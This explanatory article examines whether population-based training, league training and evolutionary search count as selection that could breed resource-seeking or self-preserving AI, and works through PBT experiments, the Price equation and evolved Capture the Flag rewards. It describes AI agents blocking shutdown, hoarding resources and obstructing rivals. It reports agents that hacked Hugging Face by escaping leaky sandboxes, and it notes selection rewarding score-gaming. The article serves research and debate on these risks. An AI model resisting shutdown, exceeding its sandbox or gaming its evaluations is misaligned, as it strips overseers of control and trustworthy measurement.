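# Population-based training, league training and evolutionary search as selection among AI systems

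## The claim that AI lacks evolved drives, and what counts as selection

Most machine-learning systems begin as a single set of numbers, which a training algorithm adjusts in small steps until the system does its task well. Some methods also keep a population (a set of agents, programs or prompts), test every member, copy those that score well and discard the rest. In population-based training, the members are neural networks partway through their training. League training uses agents that play a game against one another, and evolutionary search uses pieces of code or text. Engineers borrowed the idea and much of its vocabulary from biology.

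Some researchers fear that capable AI systems will resist shutdown, gather resources and push humans aside. A common reply, the anthropomorphism objection, is that the urge to do such things comes from natural selection, and that because engineers build AI rather than evolve it, the fear projects an animal's motives onto a machine. The strength of this objection depends partly on what happens in training methods that copy the systems that perform well and discard those that perform poorly.

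### The objection, premise by premise

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argues that AI has no survival instinct or impulse to dominate because, in the words of its subheading, AI "never needed to evolve". The essay treats intelligence as an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, that helps an animal get what it wants but does not determine what it wants. It argues that humans confuse the two because, in their history as often violent primates, intelligence was a route to social rank. Natural selection wired a drive to survive into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

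Zador and LeCun support their claim with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Male elephants do fight for rank, because only the strongest get to mate. The comparison is decent evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a desire for power. The essay makes less of the difference between the sexes. Male and female elephants belong to the same species and have the same kind of brain, but they face different competition. Selection seems to have produced fighting where it was advantageous and cooperation elsewhere.

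Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Drives for survival and dominance come from natural selection, and intelligence does not produce them.
2. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
3. An AI system can get such drives from no other source, unless its designers build them in.
4. Designers will not build them in.
5. So AI systems will not have these drives, and a takeover by them is very unlikely.

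The 2019 essay states its claims about natural selection explicitly, but its conclusion also depends on a mostly unstated assumption that drives cannot come from any other source. Evolution can produce a trait without being the only way to get it. Birds evolved the ability to fly, for example, but aeroplanes fly without having evolved.

LeCun has since addressed what designers will do. ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports that an interviewer at a conference in India in February 2026 asked him about world domination by a future superintelligence. LeCun answered that the human desire to dominate comes from being social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will have it only "if we hardwire it into them", which he said nobody will do. He also argued at the event that large language models will never reach superintelligence.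 That is a separate argument about capability, and it gets weaker as systems improve, whereas the argument about drives is meant to hold however capable they become.

"Hardwire" doesn't fit well with how engineers build neural networks. They write a training procedure and choose a score, and most of the behaviour comes from training without anyone having specified it. A designer who would never program dominance into a system might still choose a score that dominance happens to raise.

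The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument for years. In an exchange that readers discuss in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, he ridiculed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and called most of the doom scenarios preposterous. Alexander (2026) replied at length in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and in November Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Days later, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) hosted Pinker on a podcast whose first advertised question was whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

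The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a more careful, conditional version of the claim. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that whether a superintelligent computer should frighten anyone depends on whether it evolved by natural selection, a brutally competitive process that tends to produce selfish creatures. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, he expects AI to have no instinct for self-preservation unless people let it evolve through "blind natural selection". Cashmore (2026) similarly argues in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* that machines have no human drives, but that a system that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself.

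Put that way, the objection is partly an empirical claim, and it contains two questions that are easy to run together. One is whether some AI training is selection in the sense that biologists give the word. The other is whether selection, where it does act on AI systems, makes them more acquisitive, meaning more inclined to gather or hold resources, territory or influence beyond what the task in hand needs. A yes to one leaves the other open. Dog breeders practise selection, and many of their breeds are a good deal gentler than wolves. Boudry makes the same point in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026): selection does not by itself imply selfishness, because everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. (Whether human control of AI's reproduction is firm enough to keep it tame is a dispute of its own.)

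### Wanting resources and using them

An agent may value resources for themselves, as a miser values money, and keep gathering them when they serve no other goal. Or it may gather them as a means to something else. A delivery robot returns to its charger because it cannot deliver parcels with a flat battery. Even gathering more than it currently needs can be a means, since a reserve is useful to any agent that cannot foresee what its task will require.

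Counting what an agent collects doesn't show whether it seeks a resource as a means to something else or has a drive to collect it. If the resource stops being useful, an agent that sought it as a means should stop collecting it once it has registered the change, while an agent with a drive will carry on. If an experiment finds more gathering after selection but never tests the agents in a setting where gathering is pointless, we can't tell which kind of agent it has produced.

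Evolution can turn a means to survival into something wanted for its own sake. Sugar mattered to human ancestors as a source of energy, and selection left their descendants with a liking for sweetness itself, which persists where calories are plentiful and even harmful. If the worry about selection among AI systems is about drives at all, it is roughly that they could come to want things for their own sake in the same way.

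The main reply to the anthropomorphism objection doesn't appeal to selection. It relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal, so capable agents tend to seek them as means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sums up the point about survival as "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead." In the journal article *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich cite Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) for the thesis, and quote Omohundro's prediction that AIs "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly construct them otherwise. "Drive" here means a tendency that follows from having goals, not an instinct. Suppose an agent has a goal and can predict how events affect its chances of reaching it. Shutdown lowers those chances, and extra resources usually raise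 them. If the agent picks plans by their chance of success, it will therefore lean towards plans in which it keeps running and is well supplied.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, makes the same argument, that an agent able to form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to reach the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects there that humans do not behave like this, since someone fetching a friend a cup of coffee does not start by amassing all the world's resources. That is true, and it counts against the extreme form of the thesis, but less against the moderate one. The person fetching coffee does take a wallet, and stops there because coffee is a small task and because people care about many other things. How far an artificial agent goes should likewise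 depend on the size of its task, how far ahead it plans and what else its training has made it weigh.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo disagrees with Hinton more deeply. He thinks a system cares about its survival only if it has something like a body, whose parts depend on one another and would fall apart without constant upkeep. For such a system, staying alive is the core goal and cannot be a subgoal. He may well be right about what it takes to care, but an agent that blocks its own shutdown to finish a job causes the same trouble whether or not it cares about surviving.

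LeCun's comments on recent incidents fall on the same side of this distinction, perhaps unintentionally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun said the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and he blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right, a task, some skill and a flawed sandbox were enough for the break-in, without any drive for power. Believers in instrumental convergence would have predicted something close to this.

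The anthropomorphism objection could be entirely right about drives and still fail to show that AI is safe, so selection is worth examining separately. Boudry notes in Quillette that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related, whereas natural selection has produced selfish and aggressive creatures and works in computers as well as in living things. Selection could also act on systems far too simple to plan.

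### Training one system and comparing many

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers called parameters. Engineers usually set these by gradient descent. They pick a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. The algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and the loss is (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the slope is −6. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the new value is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. After enough repetitions, θ settles very near 3. Language models acquire most of their knowledge this way, with the loss measuring how badly they predict the next piece of a text.

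This procedure updates a single θ over time, without comparing it to competing candidates or copying it to produce new ones. If all AI training worked this way, it would be hard to fault the premise that AI never went through selection.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a right answer. An agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated maze, and receives a number that depends on how things went. The algorithm then makes the actions that preceded high rewards more probable. An agent that starts out turning left and right equally often, and earns 1 for left and 0 for right, ends up nearly always turning left. The actions compete within a single agent, since one gains probability at the expense of another. In simple cases, the change follows the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of rival types in a population change.

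Learning of either kind within one agent is the inner loop. The settings it doesn't change, such as the learning rate, are called hyperparameters. An outer loop compares several agents and selects which to copy or change. An engineer who trains five networks at five learning rates and keeps the best is running an outer loop by hand. If a program compares the agents and starts each new round from copies of the last round's winners, the process is a population method.

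The inner and outer loops can reward different things. The inner loop might reward an agent for finishing deliveries, while the outer loop keeps the agents that finished ahead of their rivals. An agent that learned to obstruct the others would then leave more copies, even though no reward signal included a term for obstruction.

### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out what a population needs to evolve by natural selection. Its members must differ (variation). The differences must affect how many offspring they leave (differential fitness). And offspring must resemble their parents more than the rest of the population (heredity). None of these conditions requires DNA, sex, death or a natural habitat, so a set of computer programs can meet them.

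An engineer who trains five networks and keeps the best one easily meets two of the three conditions for selection, because the networks differ and their differences decide which one survives. The third condition, inheritance, is missing if the next five networks start again from random parameters and random learning rates. This is random search, which can run for a thousand rounds without the population changing in any direction. If the next five start from the winner's parameters instead, all three conditions hold and the population can accumulate changes.

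A defender of Zador and LeCun could accept this and say that the essay was about *natural* selection, where nobody picks the winners. That is a fair reading. In the wild, fitness is a matter of surviving and reproducing, so whatever helps an organism survive tends to spread. In an engineer's outer loop, fitness is a score, so a trait that helps a program survive outside the test is favoured only if it also raises the score. But both processes count as selection under Lewontin's conditions, and Darwin himself opened *On the Origin of Species* with selection by people, including pigeon breeders. What human selection favours has to be found out case by case.

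### Measuring selection with the Price equation

Lewontin's conditions sort processes into those that are selection and those that are not. An equation that George Price published in 1970 gives amounts. Let z be a trait that varies across a population, w the number of copies each member leaves, and w̄ the average of w. Let Δz be the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its copies. The change in the population's mean trait over one generation is then

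change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is the effect of selection. It is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. E(wΔz), the average of w times Δz across the parents, is the transmission term. It includes every change that comes from copies differing from their parents, whether through mutation, copying errors or learning.

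In a hypothetical example, four agents spend different shares of their time gathering resources. After they are copied, each copy learns for a while, which lowers the share of time it spends gathering by 0.1.

| Agent | Time gathering (z) | Copies left (w) | Gathering by each copy after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | – |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 |

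The mean of z is 0.5 and the mean of w is 1. The covariance is the mean of w times z minus the product of the two means, which is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.6)/4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. Selection alone would raise mean gathering by 0.15. The transmission term is (0 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.2)/4 = −0.1, so the net rise is 0.05. This matches a direct count: the four copies gather for 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 of their time, so the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

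Selection favoured gathering fairly strongly, but learning undid two thirds of its effect, leaving a net rise of only 0.05. Comparing only the start and finish would therefore understate selection. Had learning lowered each copy by 0.15, the mean would not have moved, even though selection was just as strong. A population can also become more acquisitive without any selection for it, because every agent learns in its inner loop that gathering increases reward.

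If A instead leaves two copies and D none, the covariance becomes −0.15 and the same copying process favours restraint. Lewontin's heredity condition also matters. If the copies do not resemble their parents, so that each one's gathering is a random draw with mean 0.5, the transmission term averages −0.15 and exactly cancels the selection term in the original example.

The equation holds for any population in which copies can be matched to their parents, but it does not explain why the covariance has the value it has. D may have left two copies because gathering improved its score, or because the test measured only speed and D happened to be fast as well as inclined to gather. Gathering spreads for a generation in either case. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to change the test or the trait and run the process again.

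### Four questions for each case

How closely a method resembles natural selection, and whether it could breed acquisitive agents, depends on what varies, what is inherited, who sets the test, and whether whatever is being selected can affect that test.

What varies limits what selection can change. An outer loop that varies only the learning rate does not directly change an agent's goals, although it may favour agents that happened to learn one goal over another. An outer loop that varies the reward can influence goals much more. A network can inherit a few hyperparameters, or all of its parent's parameters and with them everything the parent learned, including any acquisitive habits. Animals have no close equivalent to this second kind of inheritance, since a calf is not born with its mother's memories.

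In breeder selection, people set the test and control which systems reproduce. In ecosystem selection, the systems copy themselves and nobody sets a test, so fitness consists only of lasting and spreading. Boudry's condition about blind natural selection refers to ecosystem selection. Mixed arrangements are also possible. For example, people can write the rules of a contest while the contestants determine what it takes to win.

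An agent in such a contest can improve its standing by making its rivals do worse, because their results depend partly on what it does. With a fixed puzzle, it could improve its standing only by solving the puzzle better or tampering with the scoring. If the outer loop copies the top half of a population, taking resources from a competitor can be worth as much as producing them, even if the contest's designers never intended to reward taking.

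## Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) trains several neural networks in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind devised it to choose hyperparameters. Engineers had mostly done this either by training one network after another and adjusting the settings each time, which is slow, or by training many at once with random settings and keeping the best, which uses much of the computing on poor settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) combined the two methods by training all the networks at once, as in a random search, but replacing those that fall behind with copies of better ones.

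### The algorithm

Each learner has its own weights (the usual name for a neural network's parameters) and its own hyperparameters. The program repeats four operations on it:

1. *Step.* Gradient descent adjusts the weights, using the learner's current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval.* The program measures how well the learner now does and records a score.
3. *Exploit.* Once the learner has trained for long enough since its last change, the program compares its score with the others'. If the score is poor, the program overwrites the learner's weights and hyperparameters with those of a better learner.
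4. *Explore.* The program randomly changes the hyperparameters it has just copied, and training resumes.

In the translation experiments, the inner loop used gradient descent to train the networks to predict the next word, but the outer loop selected among them by BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

The paper's experiments used three rules for the exploit step. In truncation selection, a learner in the bottom 20% of the ranking copies one picked at random from the top 20%. In t-test selection, a learner copies a randomly chosen rival only if the rival's average reward over the last ten episodes is higher and the difference is statistically significant. In a binary tournament, a learner copies a randomly chosen rival whenever the rival's score is higher. For the explore step, the program either multiplied each hyperparameter by a randomly chosen factor of 0.8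 or 1.2, or drew a new value from the original range. For image generators, the factors were 0.5 and 2.0.

Here is one round with invented numbers. The program uses truncation selection on five learners with different learning rates, so the top and bottom 20% are one learner each.

| Learner | Score | Learning rate | Learning rate after the round | Score after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
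| A | 62 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 70 |
| B | 55 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 66 |
| C | 50 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 61 |
| D | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 52 |
| E | 35 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 | 73 |

The program overwrites E with A's weights and A's learning rate of 0.0010. The random factor is 1.2, so E continues at 0.0012. E loses everything it had learned, and its score jumps to 62, which lifts the population's average from 50 to 55.4. Further training then raises the average to 64.4. In the Price equation, selection contributes 5.4 points and the transmission term, here the effect of learning, contributes 9.

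Gradient descent does not change the learning rates, so any consistent trend in them comes from selection. Their average falls from 0.0017 to 0.00094 because the population has lost its most extreme value.

A binary tournament can overwrite more learners in a round. If C drew B as its rival, D drew A and E drew C, the program would overwrite C, D and E. Their new learning rates would start from 0.0004, 0.0010 and 0.0020 respectively, before the random change.

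### Results and ablations

Jaderberg and colleagues compared populations trained with and without copying, keeping the number of learners and training steps the same. The reinforcement learning experiments used random search over hyperparameters as the baseline, while the translation and image generation experiments used a heavily hand-tuned baseline.

| Task | Learners | Measure | Without PBT | With PBT |
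|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (15 levels, many of them 3D mazes) | 40 | % of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Atari (4 games) | 80 | % of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II (6 mini-games) | 30 | % of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU on test set | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The Inception score uses an image classifier to judge how recognisable and varied generated pictures are. The gain in translation is slight, but population-based training automatically produced a learning-rate schedule much like the one experts had worked out by hand.

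To find out which part of the copying mattered, the researchers tested versions with 20 learners that copied only the hyperparameters or only the weights on four DeepMind Lab levels. Copying both beat copying nothing on all four. Copying only the weights helped on two levels and hurt on the other two. Copying only the hyperparameters helped on one, and on a memory task it cut the score from 42.6 to 14.5. Four levels is a small sample, but copying both together seems to matter, perhaps because a learning rate that suits a half-trained network doesn't suit one at another stage of training. Consistent with this, learners that trained with PBT's final hyperparameters from the beginning did worse than learners whose hyperparameters changed along the way.

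### Inheriting what a parent learned

In PBT, each copy starts with its parent's trained weights, so it inherits what the parent learned. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who made it part of his theory of evolution around 1800. Jaderberg and colleagues list earlier Lamarckian algorithms among the methods related to PBT.

This makes selection much faster than it is in animals. If an agent exploring a maze finds a good route by luck, the next copying step passes the complete skill to a learner that never found it. An acquisitive habit would spread in the same way if it raised the score. If one learner in forty stumbled on it, the others would not have to discover it themselves. The habit would also have to survive later training, because gradient descent keeps adjusting the copied weights and may gradually remove behavior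 that the inner loop does not reward.

Selection only redistributes what training and small random changes to the hyperparameters have produced. On DeepMind Lab, the learners reached 93% of the human score without copying, and copying added 13 percentage points. This comparison is only a rough guide to the two terms of the Price equation, because the copies go on learning and the benefits compound. Still, it suggests that most of the improvement came from learning within each network.

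Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, give this division of labour a mathematical form. For a very large population, let f describe how the learners are spread over all possible weights and hyperparameters. Then

rate of change of f = T(f) + E(f)

where T is the effect of gradient training, which moves the weights and leaves the hyperparameters alone, and E is the effect of copying and random perturbation. (The Price equation would count the perturbation as transmission, so E is not purely selection.) If training is much faster than copying, a hyperparameter value spreads according to the average score of the networks that training produces with it. The hyperparameters then follow a version of the replicator equation with mutation added.

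Most of the hyperparameters varied in the 2017 experiments affected how well an agent learned, not which outcomes earned it reward. The Atari experiments were a partial exception because they also varied the weight of an internal reward for following the agent's own subgoals. DeepMind later let reward weights evolve in agents that played Capture the Flag.

People also chose the test and controlled the copying, which makes PBT a clear case of breeder selection. Some of the StarCraft II mini-games scored agents on the minerals they collected, so selection favoured gathering, but this does not count as acquisitive behaviour because gathering was the task.

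A learner also could not gain by making its rivals do worse, because each one was trained and tested separately. It could still fit the scoring method without getting better at the task. The researchers guarded against this in image generation by selecting on one version of the Inception score and reporting another. Both rose by similar amounts, which is good evidence that the images themselves had improved. This safeguard does not cover every way of affecting a test, and later experiments showed that PBT can reward agents for influencing their future data.

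### Short horizons and lost diversity

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for their Atari and image-generation populations. In both, all the surviving networks descended from a single original learner. When each copy has one parent, the number of founding lines can only fall, though several lines lasted for a long time. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and often poorer results, because they could settle on a mediocre solution before finding a better one. Populations of 20 to 40 did consistently well.

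PBT judges learners by their current scores, so it can miss choices that help only later. For instance, a high learning rate often helps for much of training, but lowering it improves scores immediately, so PBT tends to lower it too soon. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Networks that followed PBT's schedule reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand. When the researchers divided the population into groups and judged some groups by how fast scores improved, accuracy reached 76.5%.

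The damage can grow as training gets longer. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to move, using 32 learners and a round of copying every million steps. On a two-legged walker, PBT scored 3,822 after 50 million steps, ahead of random search at 3,309. After a billion steps, PBT had reached only 3,870, while random search had reached 7,005. By then PBT had fallen behind on four of the five robots. With the humanoid, populations could get stuck on strategies such as running on one leg, because any change of strategy lowered the score at first.

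The same researchers then kept every hyperparameter fixed and copied only weights. On some robots the population still did worse than 32 learners training separately, so bad learning rates cannot be the whole explanation. Repeated copying had filled the population with closely related learners. The researchers' method divides the learners into four groups that copy every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. A slow group can import weights from a faster one but not its hyperparameters, which protects the slow group from learning rates that fell too early. The method scored 9,545 on the walker.

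PBT's short horizon may not protect against acquisitive behaviour, because it applies to training and the score still covers whole episodes. Gathering resources is often an investment, but an agent that stockpiles early in an episode and profits before it ends gets full credit. PBT tends to lose strategies that take long to learn, but a simple habit of grabbing resources may be quick to learn.

### Later variants and language models

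In the first implementations, each learner read the others' scores from a shared store and used them to determine whether to copy another learner. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, moved those decisions to a central controller. Their system split training into short trials, each starting from a saved parent network, so the training code needed no special logic for handling the population. They used it to train WaveNet, a model that generates speech.

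Much of the later work replaced random changes to hyperparameters with statistical predictions of which values would do well. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) reports that no variant consistently beats the others and that results depend strongly on the interval between copying steps. The version it introduces restarts with a longer interval whenever progress stalls. Each restart shrinks the weights of half the networks and adds noise to them, and gives the other half new random weights, which restores some diversity. Across eight tasks, this version matched or beat five earlier variants on average.

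PBT is popular in reinforcement learning but has seen little use in the later training of language models, as Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. As far as this method goes, Zador and LeCun's premise that AI never went through selection is still true of most language models. Xu and colleagues' experiments, published in November 2026, suggest that it could become less true. They trained eight copies of a small language model, mostly one with 4 billion parameters, on tasks that a program can check. Because the scores were noisy, they were cautious about copying and allowed changes only to learners in the bottom quarter. If such a learner was far behind the best, it received another learner's weights and a perturbed mixture of the two sets of hyperparameters. If the gap was moderate, only its hyperparameters changed.

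On a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks, the eight learners averaged 60.6% with PBT and 49.3% when they trained separately. They averaged 52.2% with changes to hyperparameters but no copying between learners, so most of the gain depended on copying. Copying also accounted for most of the gain in an experiment on logic puzzles that began with badly chosen hyperparameters. Separate learners fell to 40.9%, while learners that copied weights but all used the same hyperparameters reached 70.1%. Adding random changes to the hyperparameters raised this to 76.4%.

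The hyperparameters that could evolve included a setting of the test itself, the evaluation temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Selection could therefore favour a configuration that made the test easier to pass without improving the weights. The effect was small here, since fixing the temperature lowered the average from 60.6% to 58.6%.

Other researchers make new models by merging the weights of existing ones. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, began with ten versions of a small Google model, each trained for a different field. Their program averages the weights of two parents, favoring the one with the higher score, then adds random noise to some of the weights and keeps mostly the best models. With 200 examples of a new task, it improved accuracy by up to 54.8% over the best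 model in the starting population. The basic version does no gradient training between generations, so selection plays a much larger part than in PBT. Inheritance is still Lamarckian, because the merged weights contain what the original ten models learned through gradient descent.

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) combines merging with gradient learning in a population that generates its own test problems. Four "teachers" write programming problems and four "students" try to solve them. All eight are adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to one shared language model. A teacher's reward is higher the more often its student fails, but zero if the student never succeeds. Every ten training steps, the program replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group with mutated or merged offspring of the best.

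The population's problems became harder over time, whereas a single model that set its own problems drifted towards trivial ones. The population averaged 27.0% on a test of competitive programming, compared with 17.3% for the single model, but it also used about eight times as much computing. One teacher and one student, with no population to select from, also beat the single model on most tests, so separating the two roles explains much of the improvement. The researchers say that "new behaviour still comes from policy-gradient updates", a form of reinforcement learning.

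In the 2017 experiments, selection favored only learners that did their own task better or fit the scoring method. PopuLoRA instead favors teachers whose students fail. It has a rule against impossible problems because setting them would be the easiest way to make a student fail.

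## Capture the Flag agents with evolved rewards

DeepMind's first experiments with population-based training used the outer loop mostly to adjust how networks learned. A year later, the company also used it to adjust which events earned the networks reward. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent learned from its own internal reward for events such as picking up a flag. The outer loop selected among these rewards based on whether the agent's team won.

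Hunger works in a similar way. Evolution made eating rewarding, and each animal learns for itself how to find food. Among agents from well-known AI training projects, the Capture the Flag agents are probably the closest parallel to an animal with an evolved drive.

### The game and the two loops

Two teams try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home. A capture counts only if the team's own flag is safe at its base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents trained in teams of two, on maps that varied from game to game, and each saw only the pixels of its own view.

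Each agent makes 4,500 decisions in a game that has one result. Agents that trained on the result alone learned nothing. One reason is that reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. These agents made 15 decisions a second and discounted by 1% per decision, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 22% of its value and a reward a minute away for about 0.01%. A win at the end of the game therefore had almost no effect on how an agent learned to play the opening minutes.

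The internal reward gave more frequent feedback. It was a table, w, with one weight for each of 13 game events, and the two loops had different objectives:

- inner loop: maximise the expected sum of 0.99ᵗ × w(event at step t)
- outer loop: maximise the probability that the agent's team wins

The inner loop adjusts the agent's behaviour for a given w, and the outer loop changes w. At the start, an agent received a reward when it or its team-mate captured, picked up or returned a flag, and when it tagged an opponent. It received a penalty when an opponent tagged it or captured, picked up or returned a flag. The designers chose which events brought rewards and which brought penalties, and the program drew the initial sizes at random between 0.1 and 10.

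The population had 30 agents. For each game, the program picked one at random and then chose three others, favouring those of similar skill according to their Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. An agent that the first would beat 83% of the time was about a seventh as likely to join the game as one of equal skill. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

The copying step compared pairs of agents by their ratings and now also passed on the reward table. Each weight in the copied table then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The new agent played 1,000 games before the program could change its settings again.

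### Results against people

Jaderberg and colleagues held a tournament with 40 people who had experience of first-person games. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. Two professional games testers then practised against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on one unchanging map, the testers learned to win consistently by charting and avoiding the agents' preferred routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games.

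Fast reactions were part of the agents' advantage. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48%. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an account of the version published in *Science*, describes agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against these delayed agents. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

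To find out what each part of the design contributed, the researchers also trained simpler agents. In one test, two copies of an agent fetched flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents:

| Trained with | Reward | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | Quake's standard points | 9 |
| A population | Quake's standard points | 14 |
| A population | Evolved weights | 23 |
| A population, with networks running at two speeds | Evolved weights | 37 |

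The agents in the second and third rows differ only in their rewards, so the evolved weights seem to have helped a good deal. But some of the gain could have come from the evolved tables starting with a reward or penalty for every event, rather than from selection. Quake's standard points give nothing for seven of the 13 events, including a capture by the opponents. A population with the same starting weights and no evolution of rewards would have shown how much selection contributed, but the researchers did not include one.

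### What the weights came to favour

The preprint plots three of the 13 weights during training. Early on, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag both doubled. Agents waited in the opponents' base from early in training. Midway through, they very often followed a team-mate around, but later they mostly stopped. They defended their home base more towards the end.

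A plausible explanation is that beginners win by managing to get the flag, whereas games between experts depend more on stopping the other side. The agents' opponents came from the same population, so they improved as the agents did. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues more generally that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour affects the others' fitness, so their reward functions have no clear fixed point.

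One of the reward weights that grew was for tagging opponents, which sets them back. This fits the expectation that hindering others in a contest can be as valuable as doing well oneself, though it was not acquisitive behaviour, since tagging is part of the game. Selection also discouraged selfishness within a team, because an agent's rating rose when its team won. An agent that chased tags and made its team lose would have tended to leave fewer copies.

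Like a drive and unlike a plan, the reward for tagging could also persist after it stopped serving its original purpose. If the rules changed so that tagging no longer helped a team to win, the inner loop would still reward tags, and agents would keep learning to make them, until the outer loop reduced the reward's weight.

LeCun's word "hardwire" partly fits this case, because people decided that tagging would earn a reward but not how strong that reward would become.

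### Why selection rewards the means

It may seem odd that selection would favour a reward for anything except fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explained why it can, using a definition and two small experiments. Let F(h) be the fitness that an agent achieves over a lifetime h. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h), when an agent that learns from r lives in a randomly drawn environment

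The candidate reward functions include one that rewards the agent whenever fitness rises. The optimal reward function therefore cannot do worse than this fitness-based one, and the experiments tested whether it does better.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid with boxes in two corners. Each closed box held food, which escaped after the agent opened the box unless the agent ate it on the next step. Each meal added one to the agent's fitness. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time.

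Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. When food arrived only in the second half of an agent's life, the best reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, −0.05 for being hungry and only −0.01 for being hungry beside a box that had just opened. Opening even an empty box was therefore slightly better than doing nothing. Agents with this reward played with the boxes in the first half of life and were ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

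The other experiment had a much more dramatic result. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent could see it only on reaching it. Once the agent had eaten the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The reward was a weighted sum of two terms, one for eating and one for novelty:

r = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after two steps gives a novelty term of 0.5, and repeating it after 20 steps gives 0.95.

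| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

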